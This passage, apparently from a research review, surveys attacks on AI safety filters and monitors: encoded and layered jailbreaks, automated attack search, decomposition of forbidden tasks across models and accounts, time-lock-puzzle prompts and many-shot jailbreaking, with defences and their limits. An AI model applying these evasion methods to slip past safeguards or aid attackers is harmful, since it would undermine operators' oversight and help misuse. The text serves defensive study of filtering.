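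Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, tested public chat services with 12 harmful requests. On DeepSeek's service, a known jailbreak alone and an encoding alone each failed on all 12, while an attack that encoded the jailbreak succeeded on all 12. Google's Gemini also blocked every unencoded jailbreak and none of the encoded ones. On Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, the known jailbreak already worked on 11 of the 12 requests, so encoding could add at most one success. The combined attack also used two messages and allowed an answer in plain language, so combining the disguises was not the only change. The researchers also could not see whether a filter or the model itself had blocked the attempts that failed.

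Fairoze and colleagues argue that the gap often comes from limited resources rather than limited ability. A guard has to check every message quickly, so it may not have time to decode a request even if it is able to. They tested this on 14 openly available guards and general models used as judges. These are the average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for three of them.

| Guard | Plain harmful request | Encoded jailbreak | Average time per prompt |
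|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, immediate answer | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.07 s |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, with reasoning | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.58 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.95 | 3.49 s |

DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, recognised the encoded attacks but needed tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for some of them. An operator is unlikely to want that much reasoning for every message. The result for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard is harder to interpret. Its reasoning was short, so it may have been unable to decode the text or may have stopped too early.

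### Counting the combinations

Suppose the school trains its guard on 20 kinds of rewriting, such as translation, fictional framing and various ciphers, but shows it only one kind at a time. If a pupil applies k different kinds in order, the number of possible sequences is

20! / (20 − k)!.

That gives 20 × 19 = 380 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 triples. Of the 7,240 sequences with up to three steps, the guard's training covered 20, or about 0.3%. Training on every pair and triple would take many examples, and one new kind of rewriting would add 1,180 more pairs and triples.

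The count overstates the number of useful attacks, because applying the disguises in a different order sometimes produces the same text, and sometimes produces nonsense that the main model can't interpret. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of requests written in one simple cipher, and Claude to 91%. Each extra layer makes the model more likely to misread the request, though this offers less protection as models improve.

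A guard can block a combination it has never seen if it recognises any one layer. In the test by Fairoze and colleagues, several guards detected harmful requests more easily inside a well-known jailbreak than on their own. Prompt Guard 1's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.98, and a ProtectAI guard's rose from 0.00 to 0.95. Combinations are most dangerous when the outer layer hides the inner ones, as a cipher does.

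The counting argument also fails if the filter decodes the text first. Such a filter needs a decoder for each disguise, not an example of each combination. If it can recognise the outermost layer at every step, it can undo three layers with at most 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 checks. But if it can check a decoding only by whether the final text makes sense, it may have to try thousands of sequences of decoders.

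*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for customer-service chatbots. It checks for Base64 (a common text encoding), then Zulu, then ciphers that shift every letter by the same amount, and passes the restored text to a fine-tuned Llama Guard. The system blocked 94% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts made with ten methods, compared with 58% for the best existing guard. Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. Removing it lowered the block rate by 35 percentage points, while removing the decoder lowered it by 19.

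Yang and colleagues' combined score implies a false positive rate of about 1%, but they measured this on ordinary instructions, not harmless encoded text. Their decoder also stops after undoing one disguise, so a message with two would reach the guard with one still in place. Running the decoder repeatedly could fix that.

Even a good decoder covers only the disguises that its designer thought of. *The Framing Gap* (2026) shows this with an output check meant to stop a model from leaking a secret string. When the attacker asked for the string in altered forms, checking for the exact text cut leaks only from 57% to 50%. A version that first undid the expected alterations cut leaks to 0%. The alternative is to block everything that looks encoded, but *AttackEval* (2026) points out that this would also block many legitimate requests. Some disguises, such as the character's speech, have no decoder,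 so the filter has to understand the story to find the request.

### Automated searches for combinations

Researchers have also built programs that search for effective combinations. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which an attack is a sequence of text transformations. A language model proposes new sequences, the program tries them on a target model, and the more successful ones become examples for the next round. The final test used 50 harmful prompts.

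| Target model | Best previously published attack | Best attack found by search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 74% |

Across 10,460 generated attacks, the success rate generally rose with the number of transformations. This suggests that combining disguises helps, but does not isolate the effect of combining them. The search tuned its attacks to each model, whereas the published attacks were fixed, and later rounds may have produced attacks that were both longer and better tuned. The automatic judge was also unreliable, since only 72% of the replies it flagged as harmful were harmful according to human labels. A search that rewards high scores can therefore favour attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful.

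The experiment mainly tested refusal training, but it also tested a filter by accident. Anthropic noticed the harmful requests and applied extra safety filters to the researchers' account. Both Claude figures were measured after that change. Before it, some attacks had succeeded on all of a handful of test prompts. The filters may have helped, but the best attack on Haiku still worked four times out of five.

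*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024) suggests that the main benefit of combining disguises may be variety. Its program drew combinations at random from thousands of possibilities. With 25 tries per request, it did about as well against GPT-4o and Claude models as an attack that tried 20 single transformations. A random combination was no stronger than a typical single disguise, but an attacker could keep drawing new combinations after a developer blocked those 20 transformations.

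A newer paper reports a larger effect on weaker evidence. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) combined three ways of framing a request to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and reports that success rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three. The test used 70 prompts, but these percentages correspond to success in one and five of seven categories of harm. If success was counted by category, a gap this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. One pair of techniques did as well as all three, and the paper gives results for only one technique used alone. Its explanation, that several simultaneous tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, remains a hypothesis.

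### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two groups have proved that certain kinds of filter cannot catch everything. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study "semantic censorship", which allows or blocks a text based on its meaning. Their first result applies Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

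The result covers prompt filters because a prompt can contain a program. If the pupil sends code that assembles a text, no general method can determine in every case whether the text will be a finished essay. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because the proof assumes unlimited memory and running time, but they note that predicting what programs do is hard in practice too.

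The second result concerns output filters and applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation g that the user describes, and that the filter must forbid g(x) whenever x is forbidden and the user can reverse g. For any allowed text y, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into y. Because the filter has no information about whether the user can reverse that transformation, it must forbid y too. This holds for every allowed text, so the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

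This proof permits strange transformations, such as one that turns a complete history essay into "Good morning", but a pupil with the key to that code would already have the essay. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a practical attacker would need a general method, such as encryption, that works without knowing the answer in advance. Encrypted text usually looks nothing like a normal reply, so a filter could block it.

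Ball and colleagues make a different assumption, that the filter runs much faster than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known design, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means starting with r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Nobody knows a way to speed this up by running many computers in parallel. The person who made the puzzle chose the two prime factors of n and can use them to take a shortcut. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes roughly 2,000 squarings, even if t is a billion.

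The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, which then looks like random digits. A text generator normally chooses randomly among possible next words. The attacker uses the puzzle's digits to make these choices instead, and the generated text reads like an ordinary prompt, perhaps a question about the alliance system. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and obeys the instruction. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

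The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that harmless prompts vary enough to carry the hidden digits. It proves that there is a model with a built-in routine for recovering and solving the puzzle, not that every model behaves this way. In the first version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be "contrived", but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

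This proof inspired the encoded jailbreaks that Fairoze and colleagues tested, but its guarantee does not cover them. Ordinary models can already decode simple ciphers, so the attack needs no special routine. But a fast program could also break a simple cipher, and the cipher is visible in the message, whereas the prompts in the proof look innocent.

None of these theorems gives an error rate for the messages a real service receives. Rice's theorem also applies to antivirus software, which cannot recognise every malicious program but still stops many. Most pupils who want an essay will not build a time-lock puzzle to get it. A filter that catches the easy attempts and makes the others slower and harder is useful, even if a determined attacker can eventually get through.

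An operator can also give up some usefulness for security. The school could refuse all encoded text without losing much usefulness, since pupils rarely need it, but a service for programmers could not. At the extreme, the school could replace the text box with a menu of approved questions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this would work but would make the model much less useful.

A prompt filter can be combined with an output filter. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the encoded attacks that succeeded on the other four services. Fairoze and colleagues often saw these three systems begin to produce harmful text and then remove it, which suggests that an output filter caught what the input filter had missed. The main model has already decoded the prompt by that stage, so the output filter can read the answer in plain language unless the attacker has also asked for an encoded reply.

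## A forbidden task split into harmless requests

An output filter can catch a disguised request because the reply is still a forbidden text, but when the task is split up, every reply is allowed. The pupil asks for a thesis, an outline and single paragraphs, all of which are legitimate help, and combines them outside the system, so no filter checks the complete essay.

A better classifier cannot solve this problem if it reads one request at a time. Suppose 200 pupils ask for a sample paragraph on the alliance system in one week, and four of them mean to hand it in. The filter scores only the text, and those four requests look like the other 196. Blocking them all stops four cheats but turns away 196 pupils who want to see how a good paragraph works. With more training, the filter might correctly estimate that 2% of such requests come from cheats, but it still could not tell which ones. A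 stronger filter can recover information hidden by a cipher because it is in the message, but these messages do not contain what the filter needs to know, which is what each pupil will do with the answer.

### What the answers add up to

An early experiment came from some of the researchers who had proved limits on semantic censorship. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave a small "adversary" model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The adversary broke each question into subquestions, put them to a larger model with Llama Guard 3 filtering its inputs and outputs, and used the replies to choose an answer. The researchers measured how much the replies had helped as

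leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the adversary gave to the correct answer before and after the attack. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.25 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.15. The factor p₁ in front keeps a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 from counting as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9.

With Mistral 7B as the adversary, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for the PAIR jailbreak. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, decomposition leaked about twice as much as PAIR in both subjects. Decomposition also set off the filter less often. In Mistral's biology attacks, which usually took six exchanges, Llama Guard flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack.

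Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how much a guarantee against such leaks would reduce a model's usefulness. Their defence returns blank replies at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage from each question within a limit ε. If the most revealing answer would leak L, the model can reply with probability min(ε/L, 1). For example, L might be 1 and the operator might want to keep the total leakage from ten questions within 0.5. If the answers are independent, ε must be 0.05, so the model can answer only one question in 20 on average. Honest users whose questions fall under the defence get blank replies just as often.

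In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but forbidden part to a weak model that seldom refuses. In the same way, the pupil could ask the school's assistant for a sample essay on a different war, which no teacher will grade, and have a small model on a home computer adapt it.

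One of their tests asked for programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. On scripts for hacking, the best pair reached 22% and the best single model reached 11%. The gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% of the flawed programs alone and 50% with Opus. Claude generated the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors can't explain a rise from 3% to 43%. Better refusal training would not have helped, because when the models were paired, the strong model never received a request it should have refused.

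Many harmful questions in older tests are easy enough for a weak model to answer unaided. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore generated 4,800 candidates for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and kept only 50 biology questions. Weak models usually got these wrong, safety-trained models refused them, and strong models willing to answer agreed on the solution. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with the help of each target model.

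| Target model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two decomposition attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. Gemini answered most direct questions, and jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition against it. The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the attacker's gain, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the subquestions, so splitting a task does not guarantee that every part looks harmless. But classifiers were considerably less reliable at detecting individual subquestions than jailbreak prompts.

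No single reply is forbidden, so a judge has to score the combined result. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) did this for 600 harmful aims. It had two models at a time answer the same subquestions, and four language-model judges chose the more useful combined answer without being told which model had produced it. This ranks models by how much they help an attacker, but it does not give an attack success rate.

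### Searching for the pattern across accounts

A monitor that follows a whole conversation can assess the parts of a task together, but an attacker can evade it by spreading them over several conversations or accounts. In 2025, Anthropic described a real case in which attackers used its coding agent against about 30 targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. The company recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

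Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for hacking exercises. One model handed out narrow tasks to others that were not given the goal. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor that read one transcript at a time caught almost all attacks within a single context but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

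Their alternative is to group similar transcripts from any account. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the text into a vector, which lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier transcripts. If a cluster collects several moderately suspicious transcripts, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the current request. At the school, requests from five logins for different paragraphs on the same oddly worded essay question might end up in one cluster.

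With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and blocked something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% and the standard monitor 75%, at false positive rates between 2.4% and 3.1%. Six testers who knew exactly how the clustering monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. Changing the vocabulary sometimes spread one task over several clusters, so the researchers had the monitor check a group of related clusters instead of one. Brown and colleagues conclude that clustering helps but that a determined attacker can still get part of a task done.

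Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service has no account information. Their system converts each request into two vectors. The first represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from an encoder that they trained on about 6,900 harmful aims, each already split into parts. They trained it to place parts of the same aim close together, even when their topics differ. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate makes the same decision as before. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second vector is close enough to that of any earlier request.

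TwinGate blocked at least one part of 76% of the harmful aims it had not seen in training, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came after an average of 1.65 parts had passed, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. Against an automated attacker that kept trying new splits, attack success fell from 99% to 9%, because the failed attempts also went into the history and made later parts easier to recognise. Attack success rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every part, and to 18% when the attacker optimised the text against TwinGate's weights.

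Tests of both systems measured false alarms mainly on general traffic, such as ordinary programming work and everyday questions. Neither test matched its harmless requests to the parts that the attacks needed. At the school, this would be like testing an essay monitor on pupils who mostly ask about algebra. The false positive rate would be low, but it would be a poor guide to how often the monitor flags pupils who have an honest reason to ask for a paragraph on the alliance system.

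### A limit on every monitor

Bowen Sun, who also led the work on *TwinGate*, later studied that harder case with Zhao and colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). The paper distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives.

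Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each ask the school's assistant for a different paragraph of an essay under their own logins. If all three are collecting paragraphs for a friend, they form one coalition, which ends up with the whole essay. If each is practising alone, each is a separate coalition with only one paragraph. The school's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies on them must treat the cases alike. Computing topic scores, vectors or even the assistant's draft replies from those records does not help, because the results would also be identical.

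Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender to find the limit of what any real monitor with the same records could do. It has the complete history, knows the linkable groups exactly, recognises which part every request provides, and has unlimited computing power. The only thing it doesn't know is who will combine the answers.

The first theorem covers an attacker who sends each part once and does not retry. Honest users also request these parts. The theorem assumes "role exchangeability", which means that each request for a given part is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the defender can observe.

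Suppose an attacker splits an essay into four parts and requests each one separately, and 30, 12, 50 and 20 honest pupils make the same respective requests. The defender needs to block only one part to stop the essay, and blocking the second affects the fewest honest pupils. Blocking all 13 requests for that part, 12 honest and one from the attacker, always stops the essay. Blocking them only when a coin lands heads stops the essay half the time and blocks six honest requests on average. Spreading the blocks over several parts does not reduce the number of honest requests blocked for the same chance of stopping the essay, because every other part has more honest pupils per attacker.

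Now let dₕ be the number of honest requests for the cheapest part of task h, and D the sum of these numbers over all tasks. If the defender may block B honest requests on average, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

This is the success rate on the task the defender protects worst. It is also the chance that at least one task succeeds, because the defender can use the same random draw for every task.

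Sun and colleagues built a test set of 91 tasks with 11,393 honest requests for the same parts, which gives D = 1,998. If the operator will accept blocking 1% of those honest requests, B is about 114, and

1 − 114/1,998 ≈ 0.94.

Even the ideal defender therefore leaves the attacker a 94% chance. Stopping every task would mean blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 requests, or 17.5%. An operator who cares about the average task could focus on those that take the fewest blocks to stop. But every part in the test set has at least ten honest requests, so 114 blocks can stop at most 11 tasks, and the attacker's average success rate stays above 87%.

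### What retries change

An attacker whose request fails can usually try again. If each attempt at part i passes with probability rᵢ, independently of the others, and the attacker has R attempts per part, the chance of collecting every part is

∏ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)^R].

Suppose the essay has four parts and each request passes half the time. With one attempt per part, the pupil has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting all four. With five attempts per part, the pupil has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, chance of getting each part and an 88% chance of getting all four.

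This calculation applies to a filter whose result varies from one attempt to the next. If the filter instead blocked every attempt at one necessary part of the task, retrying would be useless. But under role exchangeability, it would also block every attempt by honest pupils who want that part.

How much retries weaken the ideal defender depends on how the operator counts false alarms. If each blocked request counts, including honest users' own retries, the limit becomes

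ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (d · [R − (R − 1)β])),

where β is the share of honest requests blocked and d is the share that would have to be blocked to stop every task with one attempt each. With d at 17.5% and β at 1%, success rises from 94% with one attempt to about 99% with five, because stopping one persistent user now uses up five blocks. If the operator instead counts each honest user once, when all of that user's attempts fail, the limit stays at 94% however many retries there are.

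The attacker also learns from each of the filter's decisions. In 3,072 simulated settings, Sun and colleagues let an attacker choose among several ways of presenting requests and learn only whether each request passed. With one attempt per part of the task, the median success rate was 47.2% for an attacker using a fixed approach and 99.4% for one using a standard learning algorithm. The defender cannot learn in the same way, because blocking a request does not show whether it came from an attacker or an honest user.

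### Ten policies on real requests

The tasks are small programming jobs with an unauthorised purpose. Two commercial models refuse each task outright, and the attacker's own model cannot complete it alone. The service will answer requests for the separate parts, and the combined answers pass automatic tests. The matched honest requests ask for the same functions in harmless settings. Sun and colleagues used 70 of the 91 tasks for training, calibration and the attacker's practice, and tested the policies on the other 21. They then added 23 tasks from new families. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of the matched honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

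The table gives percentages for one attempt per part. "Blocked" is the share of matched honest requests that the policy stopped.

| Policy | Attack success, main test | Blocked | Attack success, new families | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.6 | 1.32 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite guard model | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.32 |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
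| Transcript clustering, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary with a judge | 97.6 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.38 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Record of parts with a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known parts | 93.9 | 1.42 | 83.5 | 4.56 |
| Exact knowledge of parts, one shared record | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy that stayed within both caps reduced attack success below 97.6% in the main test or below 99% on the new families. Some policies show 100% attack success and no blocks because Sun and colleagues chose each threshold on separate calibration tasks, where the best setting within the caps for these policies was to block nothing. When they adjusted the record of parts with a judge directly on the new families, it reduced attack success to 43% but blocked 25% of the honest requests, so it could partly distinguish attacks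 from honest requests, but not well enough to be useful within the caps.

The comparison is also a weak test of the published systems. The four policies with a language-model judge used a model with only 2 billion parameters and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. The honest requests typically ran to over 6,000 characters and opened with background text, so the judges almost never received the part that stated what the user wanted. The adapted TwinGate read only 64 tokens. Sun and colleagues repaired its input, after which it recognised relevant parts better but still blocked nothing within the caps. They did not run similarly repaired judges through the full test.

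The last row of the table is stronger evidence because the policy was given the exact part each request provided, so the result doesn't depend on how well a model reads. With one record for all users, the policy stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched honest requests, because strangers' requests together looked like one complete task. With a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no honest requests but stopped no attacks. Even with perfect recognition, the operator faces the same choice between combining strangers' requests and missing coalitions.

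The study also compares how often each policy blocks attack requests and honest ones. Over 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median ratio of the two rates was 1.03, so the policies hardly distinguished attack requests from honest ones. This is mostly because the researchers assigned the attacker's role evenly among requests for the same part, so the text of a single request could not identify the attacker. The ratio therefore applies to attackers who blend in perfectly, which real attackers may not do.

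### When requests can be linked

A monitor can block fewer honest requests if they arrive in recognisable groups and the attacker's do not. Suppose a history class regularly asks for paragraphs on the alliance system through a class account, and the attacker uses a new account. The monitor can let the class through and block any new account's first request for such a paragraph. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of matched honest requests. When every honest request also came from a new group, the same protection meant blocking 17.5% of them.

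Retries remove much of this advantage. If the operator keeps to the 1% cap and counts every blocked request, attack success in the favourable arrangement rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. A separate check was meant to confirm that the test set could register a good defence. In that check, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 9% and the policy that matched known parts held it to zero, but a single retry with a reworded request raised both to about 99%.

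Real services probably lie between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues sampled 800 random groupings and found a median attack success rate of 80% at the 1% cap, with most results between 36% and 91%. Public data does not show which users pool their answers, so they chose the groupings themselves, and the 80% is not an estimate for any real service.

A defender who knew the coalitions could stop each task by blocking only its last part, without affecting anyone else. Monitors do well in studies where all the parts arrive in one conversation or under one stable account because the linkable group is then the same as the coalition.

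### How far the assumptions hold

Role exchangeability is the most important assumption, and an attacker has to work to satisfy it. The parts of one task tend to share vocabulary, timing and subject matter, while an honest pupil may ask for only one part. Brown and colleagues measured an advantage for clustering, which suggests that such patterns exist in practice, at least when attackers do not know about the monitor. Their testers also reused variants of the same attack under different accounts, which helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks too.

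The assumption also requires enough honest users for the attacker to hide among. With about one honest request for each attack request on the new families, the running-summary policy cut the attacker's success rate within both caps to 40% for one attempt, although five attempts raised it to 84%. If honest users never need one of the parts, the defender can block that part without refusing any of them. Essay paragraphs are a bad case for the defender because thousands of pupils want them. Some dangerous specialist tasks may include a step that hardly anybody else needs, and a monitor should look for that step first. Overlap between forbidden tasks also helps the defender, since blocking one shared part can stop several tasks. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the parts common to more than one task, the share of honest requests that had to be blocked to stop every forbidden task fell from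 17.5% to 13.4%.

Whether 1% is the right cap is a separate question. In one of the simulated traffic mixtures, matched honest requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. A policy that blocks 25% of those requests, and nothing else, affects

0.00061 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00015,

or about 0.015% of all harmless requests. Many operators would accept that figure. Sun and colleagues object that it makes an expensive policy look cheap, since adding unrelated traffic lowers the figure without helping anybody who was blocked. Their point is fair to the blocked users, who might be researchers with a legitimate need. But an operator guarding against a severe harm could reasonably decide to refuse a quarter of a tiny group, particularly if those users can apply for access in another way.

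The theorems also count a task as complete as soon as the attacker receives every part. In practice, the parts may be wrong or may not fit together. Of the 491 tasks that Sun and colleagues screened, only 262 worked from start to finish with no defence, and the main results leave out the rest. An attacker who chose from these tasks at random would have failed nearly half the time even without a monitor. That failure rate depends on the models used, and better ones would probably fail less.

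The assumption that new identities are easy to get fits a free public service better than a school. The school issues one login per pupil, so a pupil who wants more identities has to persuade classmates to help, and each classmate can refuse or tell a teacher. In their main analysis, Sun and colleagues assume that getting a new identity takes no effort or money. Their limit under retries no longer applies if getting one is difficult or expensive enough to restrict the number of attempts.

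### Identity, cost and authorization

Stronger identity checks make linkable groups match coalitions more closely. A service can require verified accounts, use payment details or rely on a long record of good behaviour. The school already knows who its pupils are, so it could keep one history per pupil for the whole term and notice when somebody has collected every part of an essay. But this history would also contain questions about health, family or religion that a pupil would not want a teacher to read. On a public service, verification would keep out honest people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Verification would still miss Anna, Ben and Carl, because each is a real pupil with their own login.

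Cross-account monitors need less information about identity but must keep other people's requests. *TwinGate* acknowledges that storing every request indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles. Its designers found that merging similar entries cut the number stored to a quarter with little loss of accuracy, even when attackers left long gaps between parts. The service still compares each user's requests with those of strangers, however. Privacy-preserving credentials, which let users prove facts such as membership of the school without giving a name, could reduce the conflict. Sun and colleagues list them among possible remedies but do not test them.

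Charging for accounts can limit the number of attempts. If each request passes half the time, the pupil needs two attempts per part on average, or eight for a four-part essay. If every attempt needed a new £5 account, the essay would cost about £40. That might deter a pupil, but a criminal group could easily afford it, and honest new users would have to pay the fee too. Rate limits also reduce attempts, without a fee, but they slow down legitimate heavy users.

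Authorization limits who may receive a given part of the task, so the monitor no longer has to infer who is combining that part with others. The school could let anyone ask for explanations but provide sample paragraphs only in lessons where a teacher has switched them on. However, somebody has to decide which uses are legitimate, and users have to say what they are working on. The school could also control what happens to the answers, for example by having pupils write graded essays in an editor that records pasted text. That would provide the evidence missing from the assistant's records, but it would require monitoring every pupil's writing.

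## Many examples in one long prompt

A monitor looking for split tasks lacks information about who will combine the answers, but a many-shot attack arrives whole in one message. The message contains invented exchanges in which an assistant writes graded essays, along with the pupil's real request. A filter can still miss that request among so much other text.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

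In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, called "shots", without further training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word. A history teacher could similarly show the school's assistant ten comments on past essays and ask for an eleventh in the same style.

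The ability comes from how a model writes, which is by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, given everything in the prompt. After one invented exchange, refusal training still influences that prediction more than the example does, so the model declines to write the essay. After 200 exchanges in which the assistant always complied, another compliant answer fits the prompt much better. The examples don't change the model's weights, so the effect ends with the conversation.

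The filter and the main model's refusal training fail for different reasons here and need different remedies. The pupil's last sentence openly asks for a graded essay, so a filter that checked that sentence separately could block it as easily as if the examples weren't there. Many filters instead classify the whole message at once.

### What guard models miss in long prompts

*Prompt Overflow* (2026) also identifies limited windows as a weakness. But a guard can miss harmful text in a long prompt even when that text is inside its window.

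*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful texts placed among harmless Wikipedia passages. Average recall fell from 73% on inputs of about 250 words to 23% on inputs of about 33,000 words. The share of harmless inputs the guards passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have missed the drop in recall.

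Most of the loss in recall came from dilution. Adding harmless filler reduced recall from 76% to 25%, while filling the same length with copies of the harmful text reduced it from 85% to 68%. In six guards that the researchers examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five as the filler grew.

The same six guards also received 320 many-shot prompts. Their average score fell from 93 to 39 as the prompts became 16 times longer. Two of the guards, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, missed only one prompt between them across all lengths. The other four must therefore have averaged below 10 on the longest prompts. Dilution cannot be the main reason for the drop, because harmful examples filled these prompts from beginning to end.

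The guard YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11% of the many-shot prompts, mostly because 88% of its outputs were not valid verdicts. Chen, Wu and Hu attribute this to the examples taking over the guard's output. Such a guard is also a language model, so it can learn from examples in the text it is supposed to classify.

Their most effective repair needs no training. Like HaloGuard, it has the guard check the message piece by piece, here in segments of 64 to 512 words without overlap, and one harmful segment is enough to block the message. With this change, all six guards caught all 320 many-shot prompts. The disadvantage is that a long harmless message has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, a message with 250 segments has a

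1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

chance of being blocked. The many-shot test contained no harmless prompts, so its perfect recall does not show how often this would happen.

### From 5 examples to 256

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, is the founding study of the second failure, which occurs in the main model itself. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which briefed other developers before publishing the method. The attack had only recently become practical, as models began to accept longer prompts. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some could take in a million or more a year later.

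The researchers used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these, added the question they wanted answered, and sent everything as a single prompt, usually to Claude 2.0. One set of tests used requests for help with harmful acts, such as deception or discrimination. Another used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and a third used harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer with an insult.

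Five examples had no effect on these tasks, but 256 worked consistently. On requests for harmful help, the success rate was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with different code and a public set of harmful requests, and the attack succeeded more often than any other jailbreak tested.

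Examples that did not match the final request could still work if they were varied. When the request involved deception, examples that were all about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. At the school, invented exchanges about algebra homework, lab reports and vocabulary tests might lead the assistant to write a history essay, while the same number about algebra alone might not. An attacker therefore does not need to already have the kind of answer they want. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples could work as a universal jailbreak.

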